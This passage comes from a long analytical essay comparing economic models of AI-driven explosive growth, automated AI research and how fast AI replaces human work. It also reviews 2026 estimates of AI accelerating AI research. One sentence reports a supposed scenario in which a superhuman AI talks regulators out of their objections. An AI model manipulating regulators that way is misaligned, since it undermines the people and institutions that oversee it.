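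Besiroglu thought that large numbers of AI workers could make up for the tasks AI couldn't do. He estimated that if machines could do 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in AI workers might raise output as much as doubling the human workforce, and that chipmakers could supply that increase. Clancy replied that firms could always have built more cranes and industrial robots, yet growth never sped up. Besiroglu answered that each of those machines automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around it, whereas a general AI could take on many tasks at once.

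By the end of this exchange, they agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete, but they still disagreed about how fast automation would proceed with AI. Besiroglu also warned that severe bottlenecks might only postpone explosive growth and make it more sudden, which is close to the case for a late leap.

### Objections to the slow simulations

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is "nothing particularly 'AI'" about Jones and Tonetti's model. Coey thinks the model measures past automation reasonably well, but that AI could change several things it takes from the past.

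Coey objects that innovation might target bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody can direct research at the tasks that hold everything else back. In reality, those tasks would become expensive, and anyone who automated them would make a fortune. Besiroglu made the same point in 2023, and Clancy answered that rising wages have always given firms this incentive. Clancy's reply is strong for the past, because the data that Jones and Tonetti use already reflect whatever targeting firms did. Coey's objection holds only if AI makes targeted research more effective than it has been. A general-purpose AI might do that by learning a bottleneck task without an inventor having to design a special machine for it.

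Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Investment could increase their number much faster than the human population grows. But a digital worker that can do a task already fits Jones and Tonetti's definition of a machine. Adding digital workers speeds up growth in the model only if they improve or multiply faster than past machines, or can do tasks that the model leaves to people. If they can do only computer work, physical tasks remain the bottleneck.

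The simulations also can't represent AI improving itself, because they don't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In them, better AI helps research only by making the economy richer. Coey adds that AI may make research more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti set the parameter for how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones at −2, because ideas have been getting harder to find. Raising it to −1.8 would push Φ just above one on past patterns but would hardly change the next few decades. The parameter would have to rise to about −0.4 to make Φ as high as in the computing simulation.

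People might also get better at the tasks they keep. In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or doesn't help with it, but Coey points out that people often do a task with AI's help. The assumption that people improve by only 0.5% a year is therefore important, and Jones and Tonetti chose it by judgement. If AI helped people improve at their remaining tasks by 5% a year, an economy with incomplete automation would grow by 5% per person a year in the long run, instead of 0.5%.

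In a July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey objects mainly to the timing, predicting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's simulations. McCluskey expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks AI will then outperform people at the tasks Jones and Tonetti consider hard to automate, where growth depends on them. The remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour, so the elasticity between tasks would no longer determine how much a shortage of people slows growth.

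McCluskey argues that AI became general enough about a decade ago to break the old pattern of automation, but hasn't yet spread widely enough to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. As evidence, McCluskey cites AI systems' ability to complete steadily longer tasks and their progress in catching up with people on many tests of mental work. The argument is weakest where it extends this trend to physical work. McCluskey thinks robots now mostly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training, but Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

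McCluskey accepts much of the model and expects that it would produce growth close to 30% with the earlier dates for automation. This makes the dispute easier to settle than a disagreement about economic theory. If machines are still taking over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks a year in the early 2030s, McCluskey will have been wrong about the timing, whatever the value of σ.

Jones has also helped to model a much faster path. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, examine the American economy up to 2030. They set σ at 0.5 and assume that AI affects only mental work. They give three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is:

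| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Wages in jobs that AI doesn't affect are 34% higher than they would be without it, because workers are still scarce there. But nearly one in five workers in the affected occupations is unemployed, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Faster research contributes very little by 2030, though Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of that effect is probably a lower bound.

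Even this economy would not yet grow fast enough to double in four years. But it would grow more than seven times as fast as the 2% they expect without AI, while people did more than half of the mental work and all of the physical work that AI can't do.

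## Whether partial automation is enough for explosive growth

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, partial automation is enough for the economy to grow by 15% a year, with people still doing more than half of its mental work. Economists disagree about whether growth could then reach 30% or 100% a year before machines take over nearly all tasks. In published models, the share that must be automated ranges from 13% of research tasks to all of production. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how easily some tasks can substitute for others and how strongly research speeds up further research.

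### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats production and research separately because fully automating production has very different effects from fully automating research.

Suppose machines can do any production task that people can, so total output is what machines produce plus what people produce. Suppose also that a machine produces enough in a year to build 1.5 copies of itself, the economy reinvests 30% of its output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 35% a year. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this growth doesn't require technology to improve. Once machines do most of the work, total output grows at nearly the same rate, and people's share of income shrinks towards zero.

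If the machines also get 2% better each year, the growth rate keeps rising, but it would take about half a century to go from 30% a year to 100%. The economy would therefore pass the doubling test by a wide margin. The exception is the adding-up model described earlier, in which a machine workforce that starts tiny and more than triples every year can produce a one-year doubling first.

Natural resources might restrain this growth. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5% and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. Full automation then raises the share of income going to machines from about a third to 95%, which multiplies the long-run growth rate by about 13. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would grow by about 27%, doubling in less than three years but never growing fast enough to double in one. With an elasticity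 below one, resources would eventually hold growth back much more. Trammell and Korinek think that point is far off, since sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses.

These results assume that machines can replace people across all of production. If machines can only build more machines, and people are still necessary for making consumer goods, consumption growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in the consumer goods sector. If it is exactly one and a third of the sector's income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the stock of machines every year would raise consumption by about 26% a year. If it is below one, consumption eventually grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Trammell and Korinek set this scenario aside because rapid growth in consumption depends so heavily on an elasticity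 of exactly one.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect in their standard model, because production still needs people and research gets harder as technology advances. They put the return to research at about 1/3 for the whole economy, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of a percent. Once machines do the research, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. That pays for 1% more machines, which improve technology by another third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Automation therefore raises long-run growth by half but doesn't make it explosive, and even this growth requires a growing population.

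The transition could be much more dramatic. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore surge for years before the need for people in production slowed it down. If the surge produced machines that could also do the production work, growth would keep accelerating.

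### How linked research sectors lower the threshold

The 1/3 return is an average for the whole economy, and returns in chips and software have been far higher. According to Trammell and Korinek, the semiconductor research workforce grew a fifth as fast as chips improved, which implies a return of about 5. They estimate that the return for software is somewhat above 1. These two fields also make the machines that would do the research in every other field.

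Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops that counteract the diminishing returns to research in each sector. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate rises without limit, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

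In their calibration, 13% automation across the research sectors is enough for explosive growth, and 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. A much simpler version of the loops, using the returns above, gives similar numbers. Suppose machines do a share *f* of the research tasks in every sector, with an elasticity of one between tasks. The machines' research capacity depends on the quality of chips, the quality of software and the number of machines the economy can afford. If this capacity rises by 1%:

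- research effort rises by *f*%;
- chips improve by 5*f*%;
- software improves by about 1.2*f*%;
- general technology, and with it the budget for machines, rises by *f*/3%.

The machines' capacity therefore rises by a further 6.5*f*%. When *f* is above about 15%, this rise exceeds 1%, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. When *f* is 8%, each round is about half the size of the one before, and the rounds add up to roughly twice the original growth.

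Chips supply about three-quarters of this loop. Trammell and Korinek warn that the return of 5 assumes semiconductor research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If the true return is half as large, the threshold in the simple version rises to about 25%. Without the special roles of chips and software, the threshold would be much higher. At the economy-wide return of 1/3, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth would require machines to take over two-thirds of human work in both production and research, even with an elasticity of one.

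Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The 5% could matter a lot if software research can't quite sustain its own acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of the software return between 0.8 and 4. At 0.8, software research alone would slow down. In the simple version above, 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.27 to the loop, mostly through chips, which brings the total above one.

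A singularity this close could easily fail the doubling test. On the hyperbolic curve described earlier, output is proportional to (*T* − *t*)^(−*a*), and the economy passes the test only if *a* is at least 1/2. The growth rate with *u* years left is roughly *a*/*u*, so to pass, the economy would already have to be growing at more than 8% with six years left. If it is growing at 3% at that point, *a* is only about 0.18, and output rises by about a third in the four years before the first one-year doubling. An economy growing at 3% would pass only if the singularity were at least about 17 years away. A sudden early jump in growth could change the result, but an explosion that needs only partial automation doesn't necessarily support Christiano's prediction.

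### Why a fixed threshold disappears when tasks are essential

The 13% and 8% thresholds assume an elasticity of one. Below one, the human tasks set a limit, however much machine work is available.

For research, Tadepalli arrives at the same formula that applied earlier to output, (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/(1 − σ)), where *p* is now the share of research tasks machines can do. If the human researchers all move to the remaining tasks, unlimited machine work raises research by this factor:

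| Share of research tasks machines can do | σ = 1 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | no limit | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| 50% | no limit | 5.9 times | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 90% | no limit | about 370 times | 27 times | 10 times |
| 99% | no limit | about 134,000 times | 720 times | 100 times |

If automation stops at 13%, even unlimited machine work can't raise research by more than about 40% at an elasticity of 0.61. So with bottlenecks, the 13% result doesn't hold if the automated share stays fixed. But the limit rises quickly as machines learn more tasks, as the table shows. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

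In a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Tadepalli asks how quickly AI must improve for AI progress to keep accelerating. The paper assumes that machines never learn every research task and that the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Progress can still accelerate without limit if AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It has to learn new research tasks, or the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. It also has to do more work with the same computing power, or developers have to spread a fixed amount of machine labour over more and more tasks.

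By design, the model does not treat quantity as a perfect substitute for ability. In the usual growth model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. Within a single task, however, the new model treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply.

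Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how quickly AI learns new research tasks. METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Each doubling of accumulated research then raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold, far more than the twofold increase needed to keep progress accelerating. The margin for efficiency is much smaller, because each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the model requires a factor of two.

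Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. In this model, human bottlenecks are therefore usually less of an obstacle than the limit on how much work AI can do with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence.

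The result also depends heavily on the longest tasks, where data are scarce. Tadepalli fits the distribution of task lengths to 96 tasks with measured human completion times and assumes the same pattern holds for much longer ones. If some of the remaining human tasks are hard for reasons other than length, such as choosing a research direction from very little evidence, automation could slow down well before human work stopped mattering. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Because it covers only the pace of AI progress, AI progress could explode in the model with little immediate change in world output.

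### How long a temporary explosion could last

A large boom is possible even if some tasks always require people. Suppose machines can do 80% of tasks, but there are so few machines that people still do most of that work. Each new machine frees a person to move to the tasks that only people can do. Output then rises by as much as if machines could do everything. In both Trammell and Korinek's framework and Tadepalli's, this holds at any elasticity of substitution between tasks, as long as people can move freely between them.

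With 100 workers and machines that do the work of 10 more, total output is 110. If the number of machines doubles every year, output rises to 120, 140, 180, 260 and then 420. It more than doubles in the first four years, although it never doubles in a single year. The tasks that only people can do start to limit growth when output reaches 500. Until then, growth depends on how fast firms can build machines, and the elasticity has no effect.

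*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the idea in Tom Davidson's larger 2023 model. In that model, AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more effective computing power, and a big enough training run leads to full automation. The post adds a permanent ceiling on automation. A ceiling might exist even if AI could do the remaining work. For example, governments might never let machines be judges, and expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

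| Ceiling on the share of tasks AI can do | How long double-digit growth lasts | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | it never begins | 6% |
| 40% | about 5 years, from 2044 | 12% |
| 60% | about 10 years, from 2038 | 23% |
| 80% | about 14 years, from 2038 | 44% |
| 90% | about 34 years, from 2038 | 60% |
| 95% | about 47 years, from 2037 | 71% |
| 99% | about 63 years, from 2037 | 81% |
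| no ceiling | without end, from 2037 | 85% |

If automation is capped at 90% of tasks, world output grows by at least 10% a year for more than three decades, which multiplies it at least 25-fold. The bottleneck tasks eventually determine the growth rate, as sceptics expect, but this takes a long time.

Bottlenecks can take years to slow growth. Suppose tasks that account for 90% of costs start to improve by 60% a year while the rest don't improve, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5. Output grows by 51% in the first year because the improving tasks still account for most costs. As they get cheaper, their share of costs falls and they contribute less to growth. Output grows by 28% in the fifth year and 10% in the eighth, by which time it is about eight times its original level and approaching a limit of ten times that level.

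None of the growth rates in the table reaches 100%, so output never doubles within one year and the doubling test stays undecided. Ceilings of 80% or more probably allow a four-year doubling, since growth peaks far above the necessary 19%. A ceiling of 40% is too low, because even four years at the peak rate would raise output by only 57%. On these paths, Christiano would be right that partial automation can cause an unprecedented boom, but the one-year doubling he expected to follow would never happen.

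The post also replaces the ceiling with a long tail of difficult tasks, which AI can do only with far more computing power. Without a tail, growth in this version peaks at 109%, and full automation arrives five years after growth reaches double digits. In the most extreme variant, half of all tasks are in the tail, and the hardest need a billion times as much computing power. Growth still reaches double digits in 2038, 41 years before full automation, but peaks at only 37%. In all nine variants with a tail, the peak is between 35% and 75%. A moderately difficult tail can therefore keep the economy from doubling in a year while hardly delaying the boom.

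Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect that the last human tasks will be automated eventually rather than limit growth permanently. If a machine can be built for a job at any price, rising wages will eventually make building it profitable. This argument is persuasive for tasks that are only expensive to automate, but higher wages don't necessarily change a law or make people accept a robot judge.

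Epoch AI's newer model, *GATE* (2025), combines AI development based on computing power with task automation and investment across the economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE's default simulations can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50–70% of tasks. These simulations account for bottlenecks, since they use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61.

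The model's fast growth does depend on extraordinary investment. Its optimal spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate commitment. The model also forecast 23% growth in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. To lower the forecast, they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors don't know how much automation is possible, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these assumptions, growth was only 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, but it still became explosive around full automation.

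The last assumption removes much of the benefit of partial automation. Growth of 12% would still be about four times the present rate, but output would take more than six years to double. The 12% figure matches the peak under a 40% ceiling in the earlier post, but the match is weak confirmation because both models tie automation to computing power in similar ways. Both models are stronger evidence that a boom is possible despite bottlenecks than that a boom is close.

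### Limits to running research in parallel

Models that rely on automated research usually assume that more researchers can always make technology advance faster. They allow for duplicated effort but set no maximum pace. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test an improvement before they know what to try next.

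Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit to the standard model. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would help because engineers could test many changes at once. So would better software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 AI researchers and could make good use of a million. The number of researchers grows tenfold each year, while the number it can use triples. After one year it has a million researchers and can use them all, since the limit has risen to three million. After two years it has 10 million but can use only nine million, and after four it has a billion but can use only 81 million. Research effort grows tenfold a year at first and then only threefold, even though the number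 of researchers is still growing tenfold. Research at a laboratory could therefore accelerate very rapidly at first without being able to sustain that pace.

What happens in the long run depends on how quickly this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
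- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is difficult when they are copies of the same system. Trammell suggests that copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could have this problem even if each were as clever as Einstein, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

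AIs doing research also have advantages over human researchers, since they can share code and experimental records immediately and new copies need no years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Developers might also make future AI teams more varied than human ones, or give each AI better judgement about which experiments to run. Nobody has measured the net effect. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

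Until someone does this, there is less reason to trust the six-year singularity than the direction of Davidson and colleagues' result. Trammell says that models of technological development have so far left out the technology for working in parallel. Past data can show that software improved faster than the research workforce grew, but not whether a workforce thousands of times larger could keep up the pace. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

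Trammell and Korinek describe two other limits that adding AI researchers might not remove. Some knowledge comes only from using products in the real economy, so research might have to wait for output to grow. Investors also need time to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it. If inventions arrive too quickly, investors expect no profit and have no reason to pay for more research.

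The limits on parallel research apply much less to production, because a second identical factory makes as many goods as the first, while repeating a discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek's result for fully automated production therefore holds even if research can't accelerate much. If an explosion happens at all, these limits also make Christiano's order more likely, because a slower research-led explosion would leave more time for output to double over four years first.

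### How the models compare

The models define automation differently, so the percentages below aren't directly comparable. 13% of research tasks is a very different amount of work from 30% of all tasks in the economy.

| Model | Elasticity | Automation needed | Size and duration of the acceleration | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek, production | machines replace people perfectly | all production tasks | growth keeps rising while machines improve | passes, unless machines more than triple each year from a tiny base |
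| The same, with limited natural resources | one between resources and other inputs | all production tasks | long-run growth about 13 times higher | undecided: no one-year doubling if growth starts near 2% |
| Trammell and Korinek, research only | machines replace people in research only | all research tasks | temporary surge, then growth 1.5 times higher | undecided in the long run |
| Davidson and colleagues, thresholds | one | 13% across research sectors | growth rises without limit; 8% doubles long-run growth | depends on how abruptly growth rises |
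| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation is fast enough | all software research and 5% elsewhere | singularity within six years | fails on a smooth hyperbolic path from 3% growth |
| *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* | about 0.5–0.67, the range Tadepalli gives for such models | 40% for double-digit growth | peaks at 12% with a 40% ceiling and 60% with a 90% ceiling; lasts 5 to 34 years | undecided: no one-year doubling under a ceiling |
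| Potlogea and Ho | 0.61 | 30% for growth above 20%; 50–70% for growth above 30% | explosive growth, given enormous investment | a four-year doubling if growth stays above 20% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | almost half of mental work | 15% a year by 2030 | undecided by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy improves like computing | 0.3 | nearly all tasks | approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060 | passes |
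| Tadepalli | 0.61 | a rising share of AI research, never all of it | AI progress accelerates without limit in 49% of simulations | doesn't apply: the model has no world output |

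## How much time separates useful AI from AI that replaces people

Most of the models above give a figure for how much work machines must take over before growth becomes extreme. The doubling test also depends on how long it takes before machines can do the rest. AI that can do only part of the world's work raises output while firms use it, but they need time to install it and reorganise around it. If AI that can do a fifth of all mental work arrives in 2030 and AI that can do all of it arrives in 2031, few firms will have made much use of the first before the second replaces it. If the second arrives in 2040 instead, firms will have a decade to adopt the first.

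### Davidson's estimate of the gap

Tom Davidson estimated the length of this gap in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He measured it from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, so the AI has to be able to diagnose a faulty boiler but doesn't have to physically repair it.

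Davidson estimated that AI at the starting point would be worth about $10 trillion a year, a tenth of world output at the time. Even if every firm adopted it at once, the economy would fall far short of doubling. For the economy to double in four years, most of the growth would have to come from better systems that arrive during those years.

Davidson measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of tasks, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests a small gap, because human brains have about three times as many synapses, and under the usual rules for training AI, a model three times as large needs about ten times as much computation.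 Davidson points out that this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, so it ignores how uneven machines' abilities are. History suggests a larger gap, because people may have automated over 80% of the mental work of 1700, most of it on farms, with machines that were far from able to do the rest.

Effective compute grows when software improves, chips get cheaper or developers spend more. Without help from AI, Davidson expected it to roughly triple each year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A fuller model of human investment gave 12 years. When he let AI take over part of the research as it improved, the figure fell to five years. He then ran the model many times with randomly varied inputs and got a median of about three years. The increase took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

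The gap is shorter if full automation of mental work arrives early. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson gave a 25% chance that the gap would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three. Those chances would rise to 40% and 70% if full automation needed 10^31 training operations with 2020 methods, instead of his median of 10^36. Developers who reached full automation that early would still be using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap by buying more chips. This supports Kokotajlo's view that short timelines favour a fast takeoff.

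These figures describe what AI could do, but output depends on what firms use it for. Davidson expected that going from use in 20% of tasks to use in over 95% would take about ten years if AI stayed under human control, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist and people hesitate to hand over decisions. Ten years is easily long enough for a four-year doubling. But he thought the period could shrink if laboratories kept their best systems for research and then released them all at once, or if a superhuman AI talked regulators out of their objections.

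### Why automating AI research first shortens the gap

Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, because AI research faces fewer rules and the companies doing it build the tools themselves. By the time AI could do 20% of the world's mental work, he thought it would be doing 20–40% of the work in AI research, which would speed that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the research, and in his simulations it cut the time between useful AI and AI that replaces people by a factor of about 2.5. Other industries would have less time to use systems that can't yet replace people.

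In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens after AI does all the work of improving AI. They look at three feedback loops and estimate *r* for each, the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of *r* | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
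|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | about 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
| AI designs better chips | perhaps 4, less if chips near physical limits | 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | above 1 | 80% |

They put the chance for all three together at 90%, leaving aside regulation and other human limits. The software loop is the most doubtful, though it could start soonest because it needs no new factories. Its range for *r* is wide enough that progress could either speed up or slow down. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the last, while an *r* of 0.4 makes each doubling take almost three times as long as the one before.

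### How fast AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this fits the other evidence.

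The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same figures would have reached half in October 2026. In February 2026, before the steep rise, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model in the organisation's *Notes* that put 99% automation of AI research around 2032. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028.

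METR also studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

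METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D. Outsiders can't check this guess because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the staff found most informative. The staff also found that AI couldn't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

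Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Better software is only one source of better AI, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

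The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the 26% unless Claude also helps a great deal with work it doesn't lead, or the speed-up has other causes. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before.

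In a late-2026 comment under *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier speedup to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time improvement a year or more later, in which case there is less reason to expect its pace to double again.

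The other critic, Tadepalli (2026), argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In a model that weights labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training runs as the cause, but experiments also use computing power. The weakness of the argument is that Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives.

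OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of 13 models on company code they hadn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

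This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The earlier line is so flat partly because OpenAI was making its progress elsewhere. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the sudden fall in loss is mostly two years of human research and postponed spending taking effect at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indices show no matching break.

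The Anthropic evidence is the most relevant to Davidson's gap. If a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take eight years at the old pace, it would take four years at double that pace and two years at quadruple. The pace has probably doubled once at one company, and whether it doubles again depends on whether AI caused the first doubling.

### What could lengthen the gap

Experiments need computing power no matter how quickly researchers think. With Tadepalli's weights, a hundred times as much research labour on a fixed supply of chips makes software progress only about 13 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a gap of several years between useful AI and AI that replaces people gives chips more time to become scarce. Chan and colleagues say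 that most tests of AI as a researcher cover programming rather than choosing what to investigate, so the untested part of the job could take longer to automate.

Replacing the world's workers also takes far more chips than replacing a laboratory's researchers. If computing capacity keeps doubling every ten months, the 10 million virtual researchers in Trammell and Korinek's estimate for early 2026 would take about seven years to become 3.5 billion, roughly one for each human worker. If software efficiency also doubled every year, this would take a little under four years.

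Robots could take longer still. Suppose there are a million general-purpose robots in 2030, the year by which McCluskey expects machines that can do ordinary physical work. If the stock doubles every year, the pace *The Industrial Explosion* estimated for full automation, there would be a billion in 2040. If it doubles every six years, as the world's robot stock did most recently, there would be a billion in 2090. Converting car factories to make robots would increase the starting stock, but each doubling of it would bring the billion forward by only one year in the first case and six in the second.

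Rules could also slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a laboratory built four such models in two years, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. Pachocki suggests instead that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A company that reached the limit could still improve its models at that stage.

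Rules that delay stronger AI make the world economy more likely to double before AI-driven growth takes off, as long as firms can keep using existing AI.

### Two, five and fifteen years

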